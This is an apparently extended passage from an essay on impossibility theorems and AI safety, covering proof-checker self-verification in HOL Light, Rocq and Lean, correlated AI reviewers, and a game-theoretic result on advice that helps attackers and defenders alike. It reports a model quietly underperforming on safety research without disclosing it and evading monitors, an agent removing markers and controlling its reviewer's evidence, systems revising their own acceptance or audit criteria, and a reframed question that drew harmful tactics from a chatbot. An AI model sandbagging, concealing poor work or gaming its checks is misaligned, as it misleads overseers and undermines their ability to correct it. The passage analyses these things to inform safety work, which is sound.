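Test scores can also mislead when nobody has tampered with the tests. Pu and colleagues cite work by Song and others showing that the scores used to accept updates can rise while correctness by an outside measure falls. A system that can revise the criteria for accepting changes may score higher only because the criteria have changed. Later changes may also weaken human oversight if the system can revise the procedures for auditing or undoing updates.

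The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks involved teaching models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing would arguably have been right in many such cases. The result therefore does not show that the model was trying to undermine safety research in general. More worryingly, the model did not disclose that its work was worse, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Without the matched tasks, anyone who saw the 10% might have concluded that the work was too hard for the model.

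A developer could test whether a model holds back on safety research by giving it pairs of equally difficult tasks, with one of each pair presented as safety research and the other as ordinary programming. If the model did consistently worse on the safety tasks, their difficulty could not explain the gap. A proof that the model's reasoning was sound would not help, since a model can use sound reasoning to work out how to do less.

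In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei outlined legislation to gain time for outside checks. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The plan also includes testing by outsiders, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

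### Checkers that are AIs, or less capable than the system

A sceptic can object that this kind of correction will fail when it matters most. As AI systems improve, people will be less able to judge their work and will hand more of the checking to other AI systems. These checkers may share the same faults or not be capable enough to notice them.

The first part of the objection is strong. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of harmful changes. If their mistakes are independent, only 1% of harmful changes get past both. If the second reviewer is a copy of the first and makes the same mistakes, 10% get past both. For two models that learned from similar data, or from each other, the rate may be anywhere in between, and developers can measure it only by testing the reviewers on changes they already know to be harmful.

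An AI reviewer that runs automatically forms one larger program with the agent, so it no longer counts as outside the system. The theorem of Moser and colleagues about automatic gates then applies to the reviewer, however intelligent it is, whereas it does not cover a gate that consults a person. The reviewer also adds little independent correction if the agent can modify it or supplies the evidence it relies on; the agent that removed the markers needed only to control the evidence.

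The second part of the objection is weaker, because a checker does not have to be as capable as the system it checks. The tests in SWE-bench cannot fix bugs, but they usually show whether an agent has fixed one. Lean can check a proof that it could never have found. An engineer at the dam from the earlier sections can watch the water level and override the gate, despite knowing far less mathematics than the successor. In each case the checker has direct evidence about the result and does not need to follow the reasoning that produced it.

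This advantage disappears when there is no direct evidence. A test suite can show whether a program works, but not whether a piece of safety research is as good as the model could have made it, so the developer in the example above would need pairs of matched tasks. Even the engineer at the dam can correct only mistakes that the gauge reveals before the water is rising too fast for an override to work.

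A theorem about a closed system may not constrain a system that people correct from outside. That depends on whether the system receives outside input it cannot control, and whether that input would reveal a serious mistake in time for someone to correct it.

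## Theorems that bind real systems, and the case against the physics comparison

Most of the theorems so far fit real AI systems loosely, but proof checkers such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and HOL Light satisfy the assumptions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem without idealisation. A machine can recognise their axioms, which contain far more arithmetic than the theorem needs. If those axioms are consistent, no checker can prove its own consistency from them, let alone its full soundness.

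### How proof checkers check themselves

Every proof checker of this kind has a kernel, the part of the program that decides whether a proof is valid. A bug in the kernel could make it accept a false theorem. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison recalls an announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, but the solution turned out to depend on a bug.

HOL Light's kernel is only about 400 lines long, so Harrison set out to verify it, using HOL Light itself. A full verification would have to show that HOL, the logic the program uses, never leads to a contradiction. HOL cannot prove this about itself, so Harrison proved two nearby results:

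- HOL with one extra axiom proves that HOL is consistent.
- HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

To prove a logic consistent, Harrison builds a model of it, a collection of sets in which all its axioms are true. HOL's axiom of infinity provides an infinite set. Users can then form the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. The model needs a single set large enough for every level of this hierarchy, and HOL cannot prove that one exists. The extra axiom supplies it, and is uncontroversial because standard set theory already proves that such a set exists. Without the axiom of infinity, every level of the hierarchy is finite, so any infinite set has room for them all.

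Neither result is about exactly the logic people use, but Harrison argues that a proof about the weaker logic would still expose the usual kind of bug. Almost all the bugs in HOL kernels, he says, had to do with renaming variables, and such a bug produces a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity. A bug might also have let HOL Light accept a faulty proof of its own correctness. Harrison thinks it unlikely that a bug nobody had ever noticed would affect that proof, and another checker, Isabelle, can recheck it. The verification left out the rules for introducing new definitions.

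Rocq is much harder to verify. Its kernel has around 20,000 lines of OCaml and 10,000 of C, and at least once a year someone reports that it has accepted a proof of a contradiction (Sozeau, *Touring the MetaCoq Project*, 2021). These failures come from programming errors, and in 30 years nobody had found an inconsistency in the rules themselves. The MetaCoq project therefore wrote out Rocq's rules in Rocq and proved that a new checker follows them. *Martin-Löf à la Coq* (2023) notes that this proof assumes normalisation, roughly that every computation in the theory eventually finishes. Normalisation would imply that Rocq's core rules are consistent, so Gödel's theorem prevents Rocq from proving normalisation.

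Rocq can still prove a good deal about parts of itself. It arranges its types in an endless series of levels called universes, and each proof uses only finitely many. Sozeau explains that proving the theory with n universes consistent requires a theory with at least n + 1. This is the same pattern as in the finite chain of successors, where each agent could trust only a weaker theory than its own.

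Lean 3 had no reported soundness bugs in its kernel, but a few appeared when developers added features for Lean 4. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second checker for Lean 4, written in Lean. The new checker took 59 minutes to check Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, while the original kernel took 45. A second checker is useful even without a proof that it is correct, because an independent program is unlikely to have all the same bugs.

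Carneiro has also begun such a proof. Lean cannot prove its own soundness outright, so he aims to prove that Lean is consistent if ZFC is consistent together with inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sets so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. As of 2024, the proof was unfinished more because of ordinary mathematical difficulty than because of Gödel's theorem. Carneiro had found an error in his earlier proof that each expression has essentially one type, and had to list this claim as a conjecture. The earlier argument for Lean's soundness still holds by another route, but verifying the checker requires some form of the conjecture. MetaCoq's assumption does not help because it is false for Lean, whose rules allow some computations to run forever. Carneiro's checker instead stops after 1,000 nested calls.

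### A logic that trusts a copy of itself

An extra axiom can also give a proof-based agent some of the trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out. *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) demonstrates this in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light. It uses a copy of HOL (inner HOL) defined inside HOL itself (outer HOL). The aim was for outer HOL to prove "if inner HOL proves φ, then φ", the link that the agent at the dam was missing.

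They assumed that a very large set exists, comparable to an inaccessible cardinal, and then argued in two steps:

1. Everything that inner HOL proves is true in every model of inner HOL. Kumar and others had already proved this in HOL4.
2. The large set provides a particular model. For a given sentence φ, Fallenstein and Kumar's software proves that if φ is true in this model, it is true outside it as well.

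Most of the work went into the second step, because the software has to match every number, function and user-defined term in φ with its counterpart in the model. It can do this for almost everything in outer HOL, but not for the large set, because that set cannot contain a copy of itself.

An agent reasoning in outer HOL could use this principle to rely on a successor that reasons in inner HOL. But the successor could not do the same for its own successor, because inner HOL lacks the assumption about the large set. Fallenstein and Kumar therefore also assumed an infinite hierarchy of such sets, so the reasoning can be repeated. They implemented this version, called model polymorphism, for verifying that a system keeps some safety property even if it can replace every part of itself, including the part that does the replacing.

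This work provides a tool for proving things about such systems, but someone still has to do the hard work of stating a useful safety property. It also shows that if a system really does reason by proof, the obstacle amounts to its designers having to accept an axiom that the system could not have derived. Set theorists have studied axioms of this kind at length, and a designer who already trusts Lean is accepting something similar.

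### What a proof checked in Lean rests on

In 2026 AI systems wrote proofs of long-standing open problems, and Lean checked some of them. Gödel's theorem gives no reason to doubt these proofs. It means that Lean cannot prove a particular kind of statement about itself, and a mathematician working by hand from the same axioms could not prove such statements either.

Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, worked out more exactly what someone has to accept to believe a theorem checked in Lean. Earlier work by Benjamin Werner and Carneiro had shown that Lean is consistent if and only if ZFC with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals is consistent. That doesn't guarantee the two prove the same theorems. For example, ZFC with the added axiom "ZFC is inconsistent" is consistent if ZFC is, but a proof that used that axiom would persuade nobody.

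Bresolin and Mamino closed this gap for second-order arithmetic, which covers statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Lean proves such a statement exactly when the set theory does. If an AI system produced a Lean proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, anyone who accepts the set theory should accept the conjecture. Second-order arithmetic can also describe most sets of real numbers that mathematicians use, but it cannot express claims about all functions on the real numbers.

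The formal statement also has to mean what its readers think it means. Bresolin and Mamino point out that an arithmetical statement written naturally in Lean is nearly a copy of the ordinary formula, so a person can usually check its meaning by reading it. Statements that need many new definitions take more care to check.

The kernel deserves more attention when an AI system writes the proof. Carneiro explains that Lean's programming features allow malicious or confused code to add a theorem without the kernel checking it. Rechecking the finished file with a kernel catches this. A person rarely finds such a gap by accident, but training that rewards an AI system for every accepted proof would also reward it for exploiting one, much as selection favoured the agent that removed the markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment. Rechecking important proofs with a second, independent kernel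 is an easy precaution.

### Advice that helps both sides

Theorems outside logic might also apply to deployed AI. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) begin *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* with an ordinary chatbot, Claude Opus 5.5. They told it that they wanted to make a coworker unhappy and asked for strategies, and it refused. When they instead said that they suspected a coworker of planning this against them and asked what to watch for, it listed tactics, such as correcting someone publicly on small things, so a bully could get strategies by asking the second question.

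Mattsson and colleagues model the situation as a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker to find out whether a cleverer answer could help only the victim. Both players know the payoffs but may be unable to work out the best strategy. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice that both can read.

A small example shows why such advice helps both sides. A guard can watch one of two warehouses, and a thief can break into one. Warehouse A holds goods worth 3, and warehouse B holds goods worth 1. The thief gets nothing from a guarded warehouse. The guard does best by choosing at random, with a three-quarters chance of watching A, which limits the average loss to 0.75 wherever the thief goes.

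Suppose the AI publishes this plan. The thief can see that the guard uses both posts, so the thief's best strategy must make both posts equally good for the guard. If the thief goes to A with probability q, the guard loses 3q on average by watching B and 1 − q by watching A. These losses are equal when q is one quarter.

With only two options on each side, the thief could have worked this out alone. In a game with thousands of options, the hard part is finding which ones belong in the best strategies. The defender's plan shows which of the defender's options belong, and the attacker can find the relevant attacks by checking which do best against that plan. The attacker then only has to solve a system of linear equations. Mattsson and colleagues prove that this works in almost all games of this type.

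Their theorem assumes that the attacker can solve any problem the defender can, as well as systems of linear equations. Three conditions then cannot all hold:

- **Maximal helpfulness.** In every game, the AI tells the defender enough to find her best strategy.
- **Non-maximal harmfulness.** In at least one game, the AI tells the attacker too little to find his.
- **No situational awareness.** Both players get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

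Any two of the conditions can be met together, provided the attacker cannot succeed without help. The AI could advise the defender privately, publish the defender's plan, or say nothing.

### Whether the advice theorem applies to chatbots

The last condition fits an anonymous chatbot fairly well. Its answers are private, but an attacker can ask it anything a defender can. Companies can make the condition fit less well by screening users, and Mattsson and colleagues note that OpenAI and Anthropic initially limited some of their most advanced models to approved parties. A chatbot could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easier to answer than an attacker would. Neither measure is foolproof, because an attacker can invent experiences or behave well for weeks to gain trust. How far the condition fails depends on what the AI can verify and how much effort it takes to pretend.

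The assumption of maximal helpfulness fits real chatbots much less well. No chatbot gives the best possible advice in every situation, and few users need that. When Mattsson and colleagues asked Claude for an answer that would help only a sincere person, its suggestions included keeping brief notes and talking to a trusted colleague. These would help a victim but be nearly useless to a bully, though they may help the victim less than the full list would.

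The computational assumptions are also further from practice than they look. In the main theorem, finding the best strategy from scratch counts as hard only because computer scientists believe that running many processors in parallel cannot speed it up much. An ordinary computer can find it in a reasonable time for games of moderate size, so a real attacker might not need the AI. Mattsson and colleagues give another version in which the defender must divide guards of different strengths between two targets. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether an exactly even split exists, which is famously hard to decide, but the defender's plan reveals the answer.

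The theorem measures harm by whether the attacker can find his best strategy, not by how much the defender loses. The guard's average loss is at most 0.75 even if the thief has read the plan. Publishing the plan hurts the guard only by preventing mistakes the thief would otherwise have made. The danger is greater for people who never see the advice, or cannot act on it, when their attackers can do both. Real conflicts are also rarely pure contests, as Mattsson and colleagues acknowledge. They chose purely competitive games because helpfulness and harmfulness can be defined precisely there.

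When the players lack information instead of computing power, the results are more mixed. In one example with four equally likely situations, public knowledge of the situation lets the defender win in two and the attacker win in the other two. Announcing the situation every time leaves the defender winning half the time, the same as with no announcement. Announcing it only in the two situations where that helps the defender raises this to three quarters. Public advice can therefore help only the defender if the AI chooses well which situations to announce.

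An AI that wants to help can also do damage. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and an attacker who can't tell which will make only a minor attack. Suppose also that an AI knows the truth and can prove it publicly. If the defender is strong, the AI will reveal this to deter the attack. When the AI is silent, the attacker can therefore infer that the defender is weak, and launches a major attack. In this example, the defender's average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. The AI could avoid this by committing in advance to stay silent.

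The theorem, then, supports the conclusion that when a chatbot's users are anonymous, improving its answers for people defending themselves will sometimes improve them for attackers too, and that screening users can reduce the problem. It does not show how large the trade-off is for any particular question.

### Dardashti's case against stopping

The comparison with physics has supported looking for ways around each theorem. Dardashti gives a logical and a historical reason for doing so. The logical reason, given at the start, is that the contradiction does not determine which element to give up. Nobody can rule out every wider mathematical structure, because there is no list of them to check. He therefore considers no-go theorems, at first, unreliable grounds for ending a line of research.

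The history includes von Neumann's proof and the Coleman–Mandula theorem, both already described, and two other cases. In 1981 Holger Nielsen and Masao Ninomiya proved that physicists could not simulate particles such as neutrinos on a lattice, the grid of points they use for computer calculations. David Kaplan and Yigal Shamir later got around this by giving the lattice an extra dimension. In 1980 Steven Weinberg and Edward Witten proved that gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity, could not be made of smaller parts in a relativistic quantum field theory. Physicists have since found many exceptions, including string theory. Dardashti suggests that physicists may well find ways around today's no-go theorems too.

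The Coleman–Mandula theorem is especially good evidence for him because physicists had approached it so carefully. William McGlinn proved a simple version in 1964, Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh removed one restrictive assumption in 1965, and Coleman and Mandula removed others in 1967. This work weakened the stated assumptions, but nobody questioned the ordinary Lie algebras that all three proofs used.

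### Objections to the historical argument

Dardashti chose these four no-go theorems because physicists had got around them, so we can't use them to estimate how often such theorems fail. Such cases are also more interesting to write about than theorems that kept people from wasting their time. A fair estimate would need a list of no-go theorems compiled without knowing which had held up. That list would include Bell's theorem, which has withstood six decades of attempts to get around it, and the no-cloning theorem, which is a good reason not to try to build a perfect copier of unknown quantum states.

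Even the four failures are less damning than they sound. Physicists did not refute the theorems of Coleman and Mandula or of Nielsen and Ninomiya. They found out what they had to change, and the change had drawbacks, such as an extra dimension in every calculation. The mistake was to read a conditional result as an unconditional one. Dardashti would agree, since his advice applies to theorems "at first", and he thinks the case for impossibility grows stronger as one alternative after another fails. By that standard, Gödel's theorem deserves more deference than a theorem published last month, because people have been trying to get around it for 95 years.

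A more basic objection is that engineers design AI systems, whereas physicists cannot change how particles behave. An engineer who dislikes a theorem's premise can often build a system that violates it, for example one that accepts updates only within a region that someone has already verified. Ways around a theorem should therefore be easier to find in AI than in physics. Nielsen and Ninomiya's theorem is the closest of Dardashti's cases to engineering, because the goal was to do certain calculations and the extra dimension was acceptable for that purpose.

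On the other hand, people can know exactly what they have built. Nobody can be sure which mathematical structure is right for nature, and this uncertainty is central to Dardashti's argument. Gödel's theorem applies directly to Lean because its axioms are written down, which removes that uncertainty. Trained neural networks fall somewhere between Lean and electrons. People made them but have to run experiments to find out what they have learned, so Dardashti's caution applies more strongly to them than to Lean.

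The physics comparison can also make people too relaxed. Electrons do not adapt to an experimenter's methods, but an attacker or a model trained against a gate may find the cases where a method fails. The consequences of error also differ, since a physicist who wrongly ignores a no-go theorem loses some years of work, while a developer who wrongly ignores a theorem about safety may release a dangerous system. Looking for a way around a theorem is sensible in both fields, but acting as though one exists before anybody has found it is much riskier in AI.

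### Impossibility results as warnings

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, see such theorems as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for people working on AI safety and policy. They list more than forty results and sort them by cause: limits on deduction, limits on learning from finite experience, situations the available data can't distinguish, conflicts between goals, and problems that would take too long to solve.

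The list is useful partly because Brcic and Yampolskiy are frank about its weaknesses. They mark several entries as unproved, including Goodhart's law (a measure stops being reliable when people optimise for it), and say that some theorems are too narrow or have hidden assumptions. The survey includes a proof that people cannot safely control a superior intelligence. They observe that this proof applies equally well to any sufficiently complex agent, including a human, and even to an agent's control of itself. People control themselves and one another to a useful degree, so the control that the proof rules out must be much stricter than the kind people need.

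They mainly conclude that deduction rules out guarantees of 100%. This is a good reason to distrust anyone who promises one, but it is little help in choosing between a system that fails once in a thousand uses and one that fails once in a billion.

In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) uses the theorems to warn more broadly that no one can solve alignment once and for all by verifying a property of a model. Großmann cites results showing that even simple properties of neural networks can be very hard to verify, but concedes that these results concern the worst case and do not rule out verifying restricted systems. The conclusion is reasonable, but the theorems do little to support it. Großmann's better arguments would hold even if verification were easy: human values differ and change, AI systems may themselves change them, and well-behaved systems can still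 cause harm together.

### Impossibility results as design rules

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) defends the more optimistic view that every fundamental limit on AI is also a design rule. To count as a design rule, an impossibility result must have a boundary that designers can calculate from known features of the system, a definite penalty for crossing it, and a rule for what to do instead. The model is Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication, which gives the maximum rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably and shows that suitable codes can approach that rate.

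The main example in Guo's thesis is the number of reasoning steps a language model can carry out before its accuracy collapses. Guo argues that this limit depends on the number and width of the model's layers, and that training cannot change it. Guo measured limits between 19 and 31 steps for twelve architectures. The model can reason step by step through a task that needs fewer steps than its limit. Guo recommends that designers check the answer several times if a task goes somewhat over the limit, and use an external tool if it needs more than twice the limit.

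This is far more useful to an engineer than a statement that models make mistakes. However, the theorem determines only roughly how the limit grows with model size. The specific numbers, and therefore the design rule, depend on a constant that Guo fitted to measurements. Two of the models, GPT-2 Medium and Llama-2 13B, are also far weaker than the systems of late 2026.

Guo's definition is a good test of how practical a theorem is, and some of the earlier theorems pass it better than others. Quantum copying has an exact boundary at a fidelity of 5/6, and there is a machine that reaches it. Proof checkers have a clear boundary, since proving a theory with n universes consistent requires at least one more universe, and a clear rule, which is to add an axiom and say so. The Löbian obstacle does worse because it provides no measure of what a system that does not reason by proof would lose by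 ignoring it.

### Whether the formalism creates the problem

Some critics think the Löbian obstacle results from the logic researchers chose for describing agents. They argue that beliefs and trust are awkward to express as statements about provability, and that the requirement for an agent to trust an unlimited series of successors comes from the framework, not from anything a computer has to do. They would describe agents directly as programs. Rice's theorem then becomes the main limit, but programs can often work around it with a test that recognises some equivalent programs and rejects all others. No program can certify that its own hardware works, so every approach has to rely on some unproven assumption anyway.

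The critics are right about agents that merely resemble theorem provers, such as those that weigh probabilities. But Löb's theorem still applies when agents are described as programs, as Critch showed with two FairBots that search for proofs of limited length. In a proof checker, the logic is part of the program. Switching from Lean to another checker would not avoid the limit, because any consistent checker with enough arithmetic has it too.
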